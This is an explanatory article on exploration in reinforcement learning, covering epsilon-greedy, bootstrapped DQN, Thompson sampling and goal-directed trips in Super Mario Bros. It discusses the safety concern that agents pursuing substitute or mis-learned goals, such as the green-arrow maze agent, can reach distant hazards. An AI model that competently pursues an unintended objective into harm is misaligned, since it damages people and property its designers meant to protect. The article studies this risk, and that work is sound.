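# Exploration by substitute objectives: how agents are made to pursue other goals while learning, and when that is more dangerous than random actions

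## How learning agents explore, and what it means to replace their objective

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Nobody tells it which action was correct, and it learns only about actions it has tried, so it has to explore by trying some whose results it cannot foresee. The simplest way to explore is to act at random now and then. Another is to give the agent a substitute objective for a while, such as reaching a random destination, earning an invented reward, or finding any place it has not yet been. Substitute objectives often lead an agent to things that random actions miss, but they also mean that a competent agent temporarily works towards an aim that nobody wants for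 its own sake.

### A small grid world

As a simple example, an agent moves around a room divided into a nine-by-nine grid of squares. It starts in the middle of the top row. On each step it takes one of four actions (up, down, left or right) and moves one square in that direction, unless a wall stops it. The square it stands on is its state. In a video game the state might be the picture on the screen, and for a robot it might be the positions and speeds of its joints. An episode is one run from the start to a reset. In this room an episode ends when the agent reaches the bottom row, and the agent then returns to its starting square for the next one.

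A reward function gives a number to each state or action. Here it gives 1 to the middle square of the bottom row, 10 to the bottom right corner, and 0 to everything else. The return is the total reward from some moment on, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, walking straight down takes eight moves and yields a return of 0.9⁷ × 1, or about 0.48. Walking to the corner takes twelve moves and yields 0.9¹¹ × 10, or about 3.1. The corner is therefore much better, but the agent starts with no information about either destination.

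A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. "Always go down" and "toss a coin between left and right" are both policies. A value function estimates the return an agent can expect from a state, or from taking a particular action in a state, if it follows a given policy from then on. Under "always go down", the value is 0.48 for the starting square, 1 for the square just above the small reward, and about 4.8 for the top right square, though an agent that has never been near the right-hand wall cannot know that last value.

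### Why random steps stay near the usual path

Suppose the agent finds the small reward in its first few episodes. Its estimate for going down the middle is now positive, and its other estimates are still zero. If it always takes the action with the highest estimate, which researchers call acting greedily, it will walk down the middle forever and collect 0.48 each time. In *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021) describe the dilemma that an agent makes poor decisions if it sees only a small part of its environment, but gives up immediate reward while it gathers information.

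The standard compromise is the epsilon-greedy rule. At each step, the agent takes a random available action with probability ε, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. Designers usually keep ε small. The rule is crude, but it gives every action some chance of being chosen in every state, and the convergence proofs for the classical algorithms rely on a guarantee like this.

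The chance of exploring a particular path can be very small, though. Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020), in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, point out that any particular run of k exploratory actions has probability (ε/|A|)ᵏ, where |A| is the number of available actions. With ε at 0.1 and four actions, four random steps to the right in a row have a probability of 0.025⁴, or one in 2.56 million. The agent's chance of reaching the corner is better than that because the steps need not be consecutive. If its greedy move is "down" wherever it stands, it will reach the corner about once in 9,000 episodes. This is still rare because each step to the right must be chosen at random, and between those steps the greedy policy moves the agent towards the bottom row.

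Dabney and colleagues mapped this effect in a similar open grid by counting the steps before the agent first visited each square. The agent started at the top centre, and its greedy policy went straight down. For ε up to 0.5, the agent hardly ever left a narrow band around that path. Even with ε at 1, when every action was random, it took a very long time to reach the bottom corners, because independent random steps rarely add up to movement in one direction.

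To fix this, they had the agent pick a random action and repeat it for a random number of steps, with the probability of n repeats proportional to 1/n². In the nine-by-nine room, this would bring the agent to the corner in about 3% of episodes, several hundred times as often as before. The method gives the agent no goal, so some of the benefit that people credit to purposeful exploration comes from persistence alone.

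This simple kind of persistence depends on an action having roughly the same effect everywhere. In one test problem, where only a single sequence of moves earns a reward, Dabney and colleagues scrambled the meaning of the actions separately in each state, and their method lost its advantage over epsilon-greedy. With actions scrambled this way, an agent can keep going in one direction only if it knows where it is heading and chooses its actions accordingly. Dabney and colleagues also expected their method to do worse than epsilon-greedy in a grid full of "mines" that end the episode, since long unguided runs would keep hitting them.

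### Four things that go by the name of exploration

Researchers use "exploration" for several different departures from greedy behaviour. These differ in what happens to the task's own reward while the agent explores, which matters a great deal for safety. We can see why by adding a pit to the room. The pit is a square that the task's reward function penalises heavily.

Epsilon-greedy occasionally replaces the agent's chosen action with a random one, but it doesn't change the agent's objective. A random step can send the agent into a pit if it is standing at the edge. On the next step, the agent will most likely go back to pursuing the task as best it can.

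Another approach has the agent act on a guess about the true objective. The agent keeps a range of guesses about the room that fit its experience so far, draws one, and behaves as if it were true. Amin and colleagues call this probability matching, because the agent ends up taking each action with the probability it assigns to that action being the best one. It may stick with one guess for a whole episode. If the guess puts a prize in the bottom left corner, the agent walks there, finds nothing, and revises its beliefs. Throughout, it pursues what it supposes the task's reward to be. Some of its guesses may put a prize where the pit is until it learns about the pit, after which its guesses include the pit.

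Designers can also add a bonus to the task reward, multiplied by a weight β, and have the agent maximise the sum. The usual bonus is a novelty reward, which the agent gives itself for reaching states unlike those it has seen. The pit's penalty still counts in the sum, although a large enough bonus will outweigh it. The bonus can also make the agent worse at its task, even where nothing is dangerous. Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober (2026), in *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that such bonuses can bias learning and leave the agent with a policy that is not the best for the task. Dabney and colleagues also found a lower median score with a novelty bonus when they ran variants of R2D2, a game-playing agent, on 57 Atari games. On a scale where random play gets 0 and a human player gets 1, the median was 16.4 for the plain agent, 17.8 with repeated random actions, and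 11.1 with a novelty bonus. The bonus often gave better scores on the games where exploration is hardest, so the lower median came from the other games.

Finally, the agent can set the task reward aside for a time and pursue something else. In *When Should Agents Explore?*, Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021) built an Atari agent with an "explore" mode, which can be set to pursue novelty alone, and an "exploit" mode, which pursues the game's score. They contrast this with the more common practice of leaving a novelty bonus on throughout training. Sotirchos and colleagues' agent starts each episode by heading for a sub-goal at the edge of the territory it knows, then turns to the main task. While the agent is pursuing a substitute objective, the pit's penalty has no influence on what it does. If the substitute rewards novelty and the agent has never been in the pit, it has an incentive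 to go there.

Only this last practice strictly replaces the objective. Amin and colleagues draw nearly the same line in their taxonomy, based on whether the task's reward plays any part in choosing exploratory actions. In practice, the boundary with bonuses is a matter of degree, since a bonus with a very large β outweighs the task reward and has much the same effect as replacing it. The cases in the following sections include sampled guesses and added rewards as well as outright replacement. In all of them, unlike with independent random actions, many successive actions can serve one aim.

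### Learning about one goal while pursuing another

An agent pursuing a substitute objective can also learn about its original objective if its algorithm is off-policy, meaning that it learns the value of one policy from experience gathered by another. On-policy methods instead estimate the value of the policy the agent is following, including its exploratory steps, so the agent learns to keep its distance from the pit partly because its own random steps sometimes send it in. The best-known off-policy method is Q-learning. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the algorithm moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions available in s′. The update therefore uses the value of the best next action, whatever the agent actually does next. If the agent goes to the right-hand wall for some unrelated reason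 and then happens to enter the corner, it still learns that the corner gives a reward of 10, and over further episodes its estimates for the squares leading there rise too. The substitute objective must still take the agent to useful places, because these algorithms can't learn from experience the agent never had.

Many substitute objectives also need an agent that can change its aim quickly. A goal-conditioned policy allows this by taking a goal as an input alongside the state, so that one network can pursue many goals. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, traces the idea through Horde, a 2011 system with a separate value function for each goal, to a 2015 design that put all the goals into a single network. In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), each goal has its own reward function,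 and the agent keeps one goal for a whole episode and receives −1 on every step until it succeeds. Early on it almost never succeeds, so nearly every reward it sees is −1. The paper's solution is to store each episode a second time as if the state where the agent ended up had been its goal. This is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent takes but not how the environment responds to them. It requires an off-policy algorithm, since the relabelled actions came from a policy pursuing a different goal. On a puzzle in which the agent flips the bits of a string one at a time to match a target, the algorithm solved strings of up to 13 bits without the relabelled episodes and up to 50 bits with them.

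*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who passes the dentist while walking to the supermarket and could use that knowledge another day. The paper's network learns from each step about every goal in a fixed set, and a goal can be any reward function, not just a place to reach. With 512 goals in Craftax, a game that generates a new world for every episode, training ran only 34 percent slower than learning about one goal at a time. Replacing such an agent's objective means changing an input. The agent can then immediately apply the skills it has learned to the new goal, whether or not anyone has considered what pursuing that goal would lead to.

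### Which kind of exploration is more dangerous?

In the grid world, a bad exploratory move can ruin at most one episode before the environment resets, but a robot in a kitchen has no reset. Amin and colleagues object to random exploration partly on safety grounds, because an agent that picks actions blindly will repeatedly pick unsafe ones, which in robotics causes real damage. They consider exploration that uses what the agent has learned more efficient. The 2016 warning, however, is that an agent coherently pursuing a wrong goal can do harm that random actions would hardly ever cause.

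These two views conflict less than they seem to. A robot arm next to a wine glass can break it with one random twitch, while an agent pursuing a goal, even an arbitrary one, might well reach around it. But epsilon-greedy is very unlikely to reach a hazard a dozen well-chosen moves away, for the same reason it was unlikely to reach the corner prize, whereas a goal-conditioned agent sent in that direction goes straight to it. Whether purposeful exploration is more dangerous than random actions therefore depends largely on where the irreversible harms lie, how capable the agent already is, how long it keeps the substitute objective, and whether its current objective penalizes the harm.

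## Bootstrapped DQN and the 2016 warning about coherent exploration

The 2016 warning about coherent exploration cites a single system, a game-playing agent called bootstrapped DQN. Osband, Blundell and colleagues designed it in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016) to find rewards that random actions almost never reach. The agent acts on one guess about the value of its actions for a whole episode, then switches to another. Researchers have since improved on the design, but it still shows clearly why sticking with one guess helps an agent explore.

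### One guess per episode

A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that estimates Q(s, a) by Q-learning, often from screen images. The agent stores its recent experience in a buffer and trains on random samples from it. It computes its training targets with an older copy of the network, the target network, so that they don't shift at every update. A standard DQN explores by the epsilon-greedy rule. It has only one estimate for each action, so it can't distinguish an estimate based on thousands of attempts from one based on none.

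Bootstrapped DQN has K estimates of the Q-values. They share the layers that process the image, and the network then splits into K branches, called heads, one for each estimate. Each head starts with different random weights and trains towards its own Q-learning target, which uses only that head's estimates for the next state.

At the start of each episode, the agent picks one head at random and takes whichever action that head rates highest until the episode ends. The experience goes into the shared buffer, and the other heads can learn from it because Q-learning is off-policy.

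The name refers to the bootstrap, a statistical method that measures the uncertainty of a result by recomputing it on many random resamples of the same data. If each head trains on a different random portion of the buffer, the heads should agree where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce. In their Atari experiments, however, Osband and colleagues found that the amount of data the heads shared made little difference, so they trained every head on all the data, and the best-known version of bootstrapped DQN does no bootstrapping in the statistical sense. The heads still behaved differently, which the researchers attribute mainly to the heads' different starting weights and separate targets.

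The underlying idea dates to 1933, when William Thompson proposed probability matching, or acting on one randomly drawn guess, as a way to choose between options with unknown payoffs. It is now usually called Thompson sampling, or posterior sampling because the agent draws from its posterior, the probability distribution it holds after taking the evidence into account. The agent keeps trying options that might be excellent and gradually drops those that are almost certainly poor. An agent that must take many actions in a row also needs a rule for how long to act on each draw. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Strens proposed in 2000 that it keep each draw for a whole episode, or for about as many steps as it needs to plan ahead.

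*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) shows why this matters. An agent starts in the middle of a row of cells, with N cells on each side and N steps to use. A prize lies at one end, and the agent considers both ends equally likely. If it draws a guess at the start and keeps it, it walks straight to one end and learns where the prize is, since an empty end means the prize is at the other. If it draws a new guess at every step, it is effectively choosing each direction by coin toss. It then reaches the prize only if all N tosses send it the right way, which has probability (1/2)ᴺ. When N is 20, this takes about a million episodes on average. The two agents have the same beliefs and use the same rule for acting on them, and differ only in how long they keep a guess.

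### The chain experiment

Osband and colleagues tested bootstrapped DQN on a chain of N states. The agent starts near the left end, which has a small reward, while the right end has a much larger one. An episode lasts N + 9 steps, and the highest possible total reward is 10. Each agent had 2,000 episodes, and the researchers counted the task as learned once the agent had earned that total in 100 of them.

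For exploration that does not plan over several steps, they give a lower bound on the expected learning time:

99 + 2ᴺ⁻¹¹ episodes

The exponential term is roughly the number of episodes it takes to get a first perfect one by luck, and 99 more must follow it. The bound is 611 episodes when N is 20. It rises to 2,147 when N is 22, which already exceeds the episode limit for any run, and to about 550 billion when N is 50.

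Only bootstrapped DQN coped well with long chains. The alternatives used the same network architecture but chose their actions differently. One followed a single estimate with epsilon-greedy exploration, one took a majority vote of the heads at each step, and one, called Thompson DQN, drew a new head at every step. The last comparison is the most informative, because Thompson DQN has the same kind of heads and random draw as bootstrapped DQN. Its failure suggests that representing uncertainty is not enough unless the agent also follows the same head for many steps.

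Bootstrapped DQN can explore a long chain one state at a time, so no head has to start out preferring "right" in every state, which would be exponentially unlikely. Suppose the agent has reached state 12 but has never tried going right there. The heads' values for that action are more or less arbitrary, so one head may well overestimate it. Q-learning then carries the error back to the start, because that head's target for state 11 includes its best value in state 12, its target for state 10 includes its value in state 11, and so on. When the agent next draws this head, it walks all the way to state 12 and tries the new action. The result enters the buffer, every head learns from it, and the agent has explored one state further. Each new state takes only one lucky error, whereas random actions would have to produce the whole run of correct moves in one episode.

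The chain is a toy problem designed to require this ability. Osband and colleagues also tried a version in which the "right" action fails half the time, and bootstrapped DQN performed about as well there as an established posterior-sampling algorithm that received an exact description of the states. Bootstrapped DQN was somewhat less reliable when they changed how the network represented the agent's position, and two of ten runs failed to learn within 2,000 episodes.

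### Randomised value functions

Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, developed the theory behind this. A randomised value function is an estimate that the agent draws at random from those that plausibly fit its experience. Calculating the exact distribution of such functions is impractical in any large problem, but there is a shortcut. The agent adds an independent random number, with variance v, to every reward in its buffer, and then fits a value function to the altered data. In the simplest case, with a separate estimate for every state and action, the noise averages out as experience accumulates. After n tries of an action, its contribution to the variance of that action's estimate is

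v / n

The values of rarely tried actions therefore vary widely from one draw to the next, while those of familiar actions barely change. Because the value of a state depends on the states that follow, the variation also spreads to actions that lead towards unfamiliar states. For ordinary linear regression, fitting to noisy data in this way, with a randomly drawn starting belief, gives an exact sample from the Bayesian posterior. The paper also proves that in small problems, regret, the total shortfall compared with the best policy, grows at most roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero.

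The paper's main example, deep-sea exploration, is useful for thinking about safety. The agent starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid and sinks one row at each step, moving either left or right. Moving right along the diagonal carries a small penalty. A chest in the bottom right corner contains either treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1, with equal probability. The designers also scramble the two actions, so the same action can move the agent left in one cell and right in the next. This kind of scrambling removed the advantage of the repeated random actions that Dabney and colleagues tested, but an agent can overcome it by learning what each action does in each cell.

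An agent that acts at random reaches the chest with probability (1/2)ᴺ per episode, or about once in a quadrillion episodes when N is 50. An agent that draws a value function for each episode supposes in about half of them that there is treasure. In those episodes it goes right wherever it knows how to, and it can expect to learn the best policy within 2N episodes (100 here). It therefore finds the bomb as efficiently as the treasure. This is harmless in the example because a bomb subtracts one point and the next episode starts afresh.

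If the bomb took away 100 points instead of 1, opening the chest would lose 49.5 points on average, but an agent that drew "treasure" would still go and open it, because it acts as though its draw were true. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* describes a remedy that allows only actions whose expected reward is above some baseline. That would keep the agent away from the more dangerous chest, though it relies on the agent having sensible beliefs about bombs before it encounters one.

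### Atari and what followed

Osband and colleagues also ran bootstrapped DQN with ten heads on 49 Atari games. On average, it reached human-level scores about 30% sooner than DQN. Its best scores were roughly similar, and it took less than 20% longer to run. Results were mixed on games where exploration is especially hard. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must do many things correctly before earning any reward, it collected the first key after 20 million frames, whereas DQN had found no reward after 200 million. But it did not learn properly from this success, and its best average score was 100, against 4,753 for a human. In Frostbite, it reached the second level much faster than DQN, but its performance then collapsed because the network became unstable.

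Later work casts some doubt on how much of the Atari improvement came from exploration. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) trained bootstrapped DQN on 55 games and tested it both by majority vote of all ten members and with a single member at a time. In most of the games where the vote beat an ordinary DQN, the single members did significantly worse than that DQN. Most of the benefit in those games therefore came from voting, which is largely separate from exploration. Osband and colleagues had also evaluated their agent by a vote, so their 30% figure may partly reflect voting.

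The single members did badly because each had generated only a tenth of the data it learned from. Lin and colleagues checked this explanation by training two agents on identical data, 90% of it from one agent and 10% from the other. The agent that had generated 10% did much worse. They think the exploration probably still helped a good deal by widening the range of states in the data. When the members shared more of their network, as they do in the original design, they did less badly on their own, but voting also helped less. An agent with a substitute objective can use off-policy learning to learn its task from episodes it spent on something else, but these results show that this can be much less effective than learning from its own attempts at the task.

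Another weakness is that when there are no rewards to learn from, all the heads may learn to predict zero everywhere, which leaves the agent with no reason to go anywhere in particular. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, fixed this by giving each ensemble member its own fixed random network, whose output is added to that of the trained network. The trained network learns to compensate for the random one where there are data. Elsewhere the random network still affects the estimate, so some member will usually expect rewards in a place the agent has not visited. On deep-sea grids with N up to 60, only this version scaled well, with a learning time that grew roughly as N³. It was also the only method they tested that earned any reward in a task where the agent had to swing up a pole and balance it, with a small penalty for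 moving.

Researchers still use ensembles, but mostly for other purposes. Bootstrapped DQN selects one of its estimates at random, whereas most of the later methods in a table of ensemble methods in *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), a survey of deep reinforcement learning, combine their estimates, often by taking the lowest. Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, applies the original idea without an ensemble, using a single network to draw one value function for each episode. The method solved deep-sea grids with N up to 50, and the number of episodes it needed grew roughly as N¹·⁴⁵.

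### A guess about the task's own reward

Bootstrapped DQN keeps the agent's original objective. Each head is trained to predict the task's reward, so the agent acts on a guess about the true objective and stops going to a place once the heads have learned that it is empty or harmful. The task's penalties do not deter an agent in this way while it pursues a substitute objective.

Early in training, a guess about the task can be hard to tell apart from a randomly drawn goal, because an observer would see both lead the agent purposefully towards a place of no importance. A head with almost no data is close to an arbitrary function, and with the 2018 modification it is partly a random network by design. The difference is that one bad experience can correct a guess about the task, but not a goal that the designers drew at random and told the agent to pursue.

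### The warning

A few months after bootstrapped DQN appeared, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described safe exploration as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. Their running example is a cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. They point out that a badly chosen action in the real world can destroy an agent or trap it in a state it cannot leave, and that epsilon-greedy exploration makes no attempt to avoid this. They add that more sophisticated strategies, which follow a coherent policy for an extended time, could do even more harm, because "a coherently chosen bad policy may be more insidious than mere random actions".

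Amodei and colleagues make this conjecture in a single sentence, without an experiment or a worked example. The system they cite had learned only in simulated chains and Atari games, where the worst possible outcome is a poor score.

The same paper cites bootstrapped DQN twice more, both times as something that might improve safety. It suggests that the system's uncertainty estimates could help algorithms avoid rare disasters, and that similar methods might help a network cope with unfamiliar inputs. Osband and colleagues similarly suggest that disagreement among the heads is evidence that an action is poorly understood, which would be valuable wherever such actions are dangerous. However, their agent doesn't use this disagreement while exploring. It follows one head and ignores the other nine, even if all nine estimate a very low value for the chosen action.

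### Near and distant hazards

A simple example shows when the warning is likely to hold. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor of 21 cells, with a trap at one end, and each episode lasts 10 steps. If the agent moves left or right at random, it reaches the trap only when all ten moves go towards it, which has a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024. If a competent agent instead heads for a destination drawn at random from the 21 cells, it reaches the trap whenever the trap is drawn. That probability is 1/21, almost fifty times higher.

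The difference grows quickly with distance. With 20 cells on each side and 20 steps, the probabilities are 1/1,048,576 for random moves and 1/41 for the random destination, a ratio of more than 25,000. For a trap d steps away, they are

(1/2)ᵈ and 1/(2d + 1)

Much of this difference depends on the resets, though. If the 21-cell corridor never resets, and a move into the far wall leaves the agent where it is, an agent moving at random takes 310 steps on average to reach the trap. A competent agent that gets a new random destination each time it arrives takes about 140, so it is only about twice as fast.

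Resets matter much less when an agent has a task and only occasionally acts at random. Suppose its greedy action always leads away from the trap, and ε is 0.1. Each step towards the trap then has a probability of 0.05, and ten in a row happen about once in ten trillion attempts. A longer episode doesn't make reaching the trap much more likely, because the greedy moves keep undoing the random ones. Ordinary epsilon-greedy exploration therefore protects strongly against a distant trap, as long as the agent's usual policy leads elsewhere.

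The comparison comes out differently when the hazard is one step away. Imagine a path of 10 cells beside a drop, where one of the agent's four actions would take it over the edge. With ε at 0.1, each step has a 0.025 chance of being that action at random. Over ten steps the chance of falling is

1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 0.22

A competent agent that knows about the drop and acts without noise falls only if its destination lies in the drop. The probability of that depends on how the designers draw destinations. Random actions are more dangerous here if fewer than 22% of destinations lie in the drop, but if half do, pursuing a random destination is more dangerous even at the edge. Drawing destinations uniformly is also a convenient assumption, since random reward functions do not generally send an agent to all places equally often.

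Random actions are thus usually worse when a single mistake can lead to a hazard, and coherent pursuit is worse when the hazard is many steps away. The warning is plausible in the second case, where an agent must be competent to reach the hazard, so the danger from coherent exploration increases as the agent learns. A new bootstrapped DQN agent can't reach the end of a long chain, but a few hundred episodes later it may be able to walk there directly.

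It also matters whether the agent survives its mistakes. An epsilon-greedy agent keeps taking random steps beside the drop however often it has fallen because, as Osband and colleagues observed in 2017, this kind of exploration never rules out actions the agent has learned are bad. The heads of a bootstrapped DQN can all learn from the same few falls, which is a considerable advantage if a fall only lowers the score but doesn't help if the first fall destroys the robot.

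The arithmetic covers only how often harm occurs. "Insidious" may also mean that the harm is harder to notice, since a robot carrying out a bad plan can look like it is doing its job, while random twitching looks like a fault. But a long route to a hazard also gives people or software more time to intervene. Amodei and colleagues suggest allowing any exploration from which a trusted policy could recover, such as letting a drone dive as long as it can still pull up. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) describes such an agent, in which one policy pursues assigned goals and a second, trained for safety, takes over when the estimated risk is too high.

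### Is random exploration safe on average?

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, made a related argument in 2019. If an agent's policy is safe when it is not exploring, epsilon-greedy exploration will also be safe on average as long as the environment is, because it only adds actions with no aim behind them. Hubinger considered this a standard engineering question. In many newer algorithms, designers add a term to the training objective that rewards varied actions or unpredictable states, and a single network learns both to explore and to do the task. The designers then have no separate, non-exploring policy whose safety they can establish first.

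Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that "safe exploration" in machine learning usually means that the agent makes no mistakes, even by accident, and that an epsilon-greedy agent can fall into a trap. Hubinger agreed, but maintained that such exploration is still easy to make safe on average. The two examples above suggest that this depends on the environment. Random actions in the corridor are almost always harmless, but on the path beside the drop, a risk of 0.025 per step gives a 92% chance of at least one fall over a hundred steps. If the agent cannot recover from a fall, a low average risk per step is little reassurance.

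Shah also objected that Hubinger's argument conflated two kinds of exploration. Exploration across episodes is how a training algorithm finds out where the reward is. It follows a rule that people design, such as epsilon-greedy or a novelty reward, and the agent does not work out what information would be worth having. Exploration within an episode is how the trained policy learns which situation it is in. Shah's example was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. Its designers varied the game during training, and it learned to go and check how much health a powerful monster had in the current match. Hubinger accepted the distinction and later proposed defining safe exploration as improving exploration across episodes, which can conflict with earning reward in the current episode.

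A developer of Safety Gym, a set of test environments with hazards to avoid, doubted that the distinction would last, because people learn without episodes and future agents may too. Shah replied that one could still ask whether the training process rewards the agent for the exploration in question.

Bootstrapped DQN explores across episodes in Shah's sense, since a rule written by its designers picks the head at random. But Hubinger's reasoning about epsilon-greedy exploration doesn't apply to it, because the selected head then directs the whole episode towards some outcome. An agent with ten heads has ten policies, and showing that their majority vote is safe doesn't show that each policy is, especially in rarely visited states, where they are most likely to differ. A substitute objective raises the same problem, because a trained policy pursues the goal skillfully even though the designers'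 rule may have chosen it blindly.

Hubinger's larger concern was that an agent's goal gives it a reason to seek information that helps it reach that goal, but no reason to find out whether the goal is the one its designers intended. He called the first kind of search capability exploration and the second objective exploration. In his example, an agent should go to the end of a maze but has instead learned to look for a green arrow. In a larger maze, capability exploration makes it better at finding green arrows, but does not lead it to try both the arrow and the end of the maze to see which is right.

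Shah replied that an agent would do this if it were uncertain about its objective, since it would have the same reason to resolve that uncertainty as it has to resolve any other. Hubinger answered that it might be quite difficult to give an agent the right uncertainty. Bootstrapped DQN has no uncertainty about its objective, because all its heads learn from the same reward function, though they can disagree about where the reward is. If the designers forgot to penalise the drop, no head will learn to treat falling as bad in itself, however many times the agent falls.

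## Random destinations in Super Mario Bros.

Bootstrapped DQN goes where it expects to find a reward. *Goal-oriented Trajectories for Efficient Exploration* (Pardo, Levdik and Kormushev, 2018) describes an agent that picks its destinations at random. It plays Super Mario Bros., a video game in which Mario runs and jumps past enemies and pits towards a flag at the end of each level. The agent explores mostly by making short trips to arbitrary points on the screen, where an epsilon-greedy agent would take random actions. Its designers say that these trips are safer than random actions, whereas the 2016 warning would suggest the opposite.

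### Learning to reach every point on the screen

The agent has two networks. One is an ordinary DQN that learns to earn points. The other, called a Q-map, learns to move Mario to any position on the screen. It takes three small greyscale frames as input and outputs a grid of 16 by 14 positions for each of six actions, or 1,344 values. Each value estimates how quickly Mario can reach that position if he starts with that action.

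The Q-map learns by a version of Q-learning. When Mario takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′, the estimate Q(s, a, g) for each position g moves towards a target, which is

- 1 if Mario is now at g,
- 0 if the episode has ended and Mario is not at g,
- γ max Q(s′, a′, g) otherwise.

Here γ is 0.9, so a position k steps away should have a value of 0.9ᵏ⁻¹, and the value of an unreachable position decays to 0.

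A single step updates the estimates for all 224 positions, whichever one Mario was trying to reach. If he moves right, the target for the position he lands on is 1. If the network estimates a value of 0.5 for reaching a coin further along from his new position, the target for the coin's position is 0.45. If he has run into an enemy and died, the target for every other position is 0. Hindsight relabelling would use the same step to learn only about positions Mario later visited.

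Updating all goals had taken too much computation for anything but small problems with a table of values. The Q-map makes it practical because one pass through the network gives the values for every goal, and neighbouring positions share most of the computation. A later version of the work, *Scaling All-Goals Updates in Reinforcement Learning Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pardo, Levdik and Kormushev, 2020), tested the idea on random mazes. The best network gave the correct first move for 99% of combinations of start and goal in mazes not used in training. After the same training, a network that took one goal at a time as an input had not even learned to recognise the walls.

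### How a trip begins and ends

At each step, the agent takes a random action with a probability that falls from 10% to 5% during training. Otherwise, if it is not already on a trip, it either follows the DQN or starts a trip. To start one, it picks at random from the positions it expects to reach in 15 to 30 steps, which have values between about 0.05 and 0.23. Half the time, it considers only positions whose best first move is also the DQN's preferred move. Pardo and colleagues added this bias because exploratory and greedy moves can work against each other, especially on long trips.

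The agent drops the goal when Mario reaches it, when it scrolls off the screen, or when time runs out. The time limit is the expected duration plus 50%, so a 20-step trip gets 30 steps. The agent computes a new Q-map at every step, so it can react to moving enemies.

Trips and random actions together take up a planned share of all steps, which falls from 100% to 5% over the first three quarters of training. By the last quarter, random actions alone account for the 5%, so the agent should make hardly any trips. Its late scores therefore mostly reflect what the DQN learned from earlier trips. For comparison, an ordinary DQN agent with epsilon-greedy exploration follows the same schedule.

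### How far Mario got

Pardo and colleagues first switched off the DQN and compared trips against purely random actions on the first level. After two million steps, the trips had taken Mario almost to the flag, much further than random actions had. With the DQN running as well, the agent reached the flag within two million steps.

They then trained the full agent for five million steps. In the final third of training, it scored about 60% more than the ordinary DQN agent, and over the whole run it reached the flag 31 times, compared with 5 for the DQN agent. An episode lasts at most 2,394 steps, so the run contained at least 2,088 episodes, and the full agent still reached the flag in no more than 1.5% of them.

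The 2020 version repeated the comparison with four runs of each agent and found a smaller difference. The agent with trips had a final score 30% higher than the ordinary agent's and a flag count of 33, compared with 9. It did worse at first, probably because random movements are enough to collect the early rewards.

Pardo and colleagues also tried the trips in Montezuma's Revenge, again with no DQN and no rewards. In five million steps, the agent picked up the first key 398 times, while a random agent picked it up once. The Q-map has an advantage over most Atari agents because its designers assume they can locate the character on the screen. In Super Mario Bros., they read Mario's coordinates from the game's memory.

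### Are the trips safer?

Pardo and colleagues call their trips "longer and safer" than individual random actions, arguing that random actions often lead to states that end the episode, such as touching an enemy. They do not report how often either agent died, so the claim rests on this argument and on indirect evidence. Mario must survive many hazards to get near the flag, so getting further could be a sign of safer behavior, but an agent could also get further by moving more consistently to the right while dying just as often per step. In Montezuma's Revenge, they saw the agent steer around a deadly skull on the way to its goal, which is encouraging but does not show how often it died.

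The update rule supports their argument. Death sets the target for every other position to 0, so the Q-map learns to avoid actions that kill Mario on the way to a goal. It learns this because he has to be alive to reach almost any destination. The game's score has no penalty for dying in these experiments, and the Q-map would not use one anyway.

This protection stops when Mario arrives. The target for reaching a goal is 1 whatever happens next, so a point in mid-air above a pit is as good a destination as a point on solid ground. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) addresses the same problem in newer goal-conditioned agents, which can reach a goal and then fall or crash moments later. Early in training, such an agent also learns mostly from short episodes that end in failure, which can keep it stuck near the danger. The paper's method needs only a one-bit signal that a failure has occurred, and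 it substantially improved both survival and success in reaching goals.

The trips also include random actions. At a rate of 5% to 10% per step, a 20-step trip has a 64% to 88% chance of including at least one. Early in training, the Q-map has learned little about what kills Mario, so the agent has to die repeatedly before its trips become safer.

Still, the claim is plausible for this game. Mario is often one wrong move from an enemy or a pit, like an agent walking beside a drop, and random actions do worst in such situations. A level with a single deadly spot far from the usual route would better test the 2016 warning, but Pardo and colleagues did not try one.

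### Persistence without a destination

Both papers compare trips only with independent random actions, so their game results can't show how much of the improvement comes from having a destination and how much from moving in one direction for a while. Dabney and colleagues' temporally extended epsilon-greedy could help separate the two, because it repeats one random action without any goal. With their 1/n² rule for durations, about 61% of the repeats last a single step, and about 4% last at least 15 steps, the length of the Q-map agent's shortest trips.

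Dabney and colleagues chose this rule because it sometimes produces very long runs. They compared several rules on a chain where the larger rewards lie further away. When the rule favoured short runs, the agent changed its action too often to get far. When very long runs were too common, it spent nearly all its time exploring and hardly used what it had learned. Biologists have described similar movement in foraging animals, which pick a direction at random and mostly make short moves with an occasional very long one.

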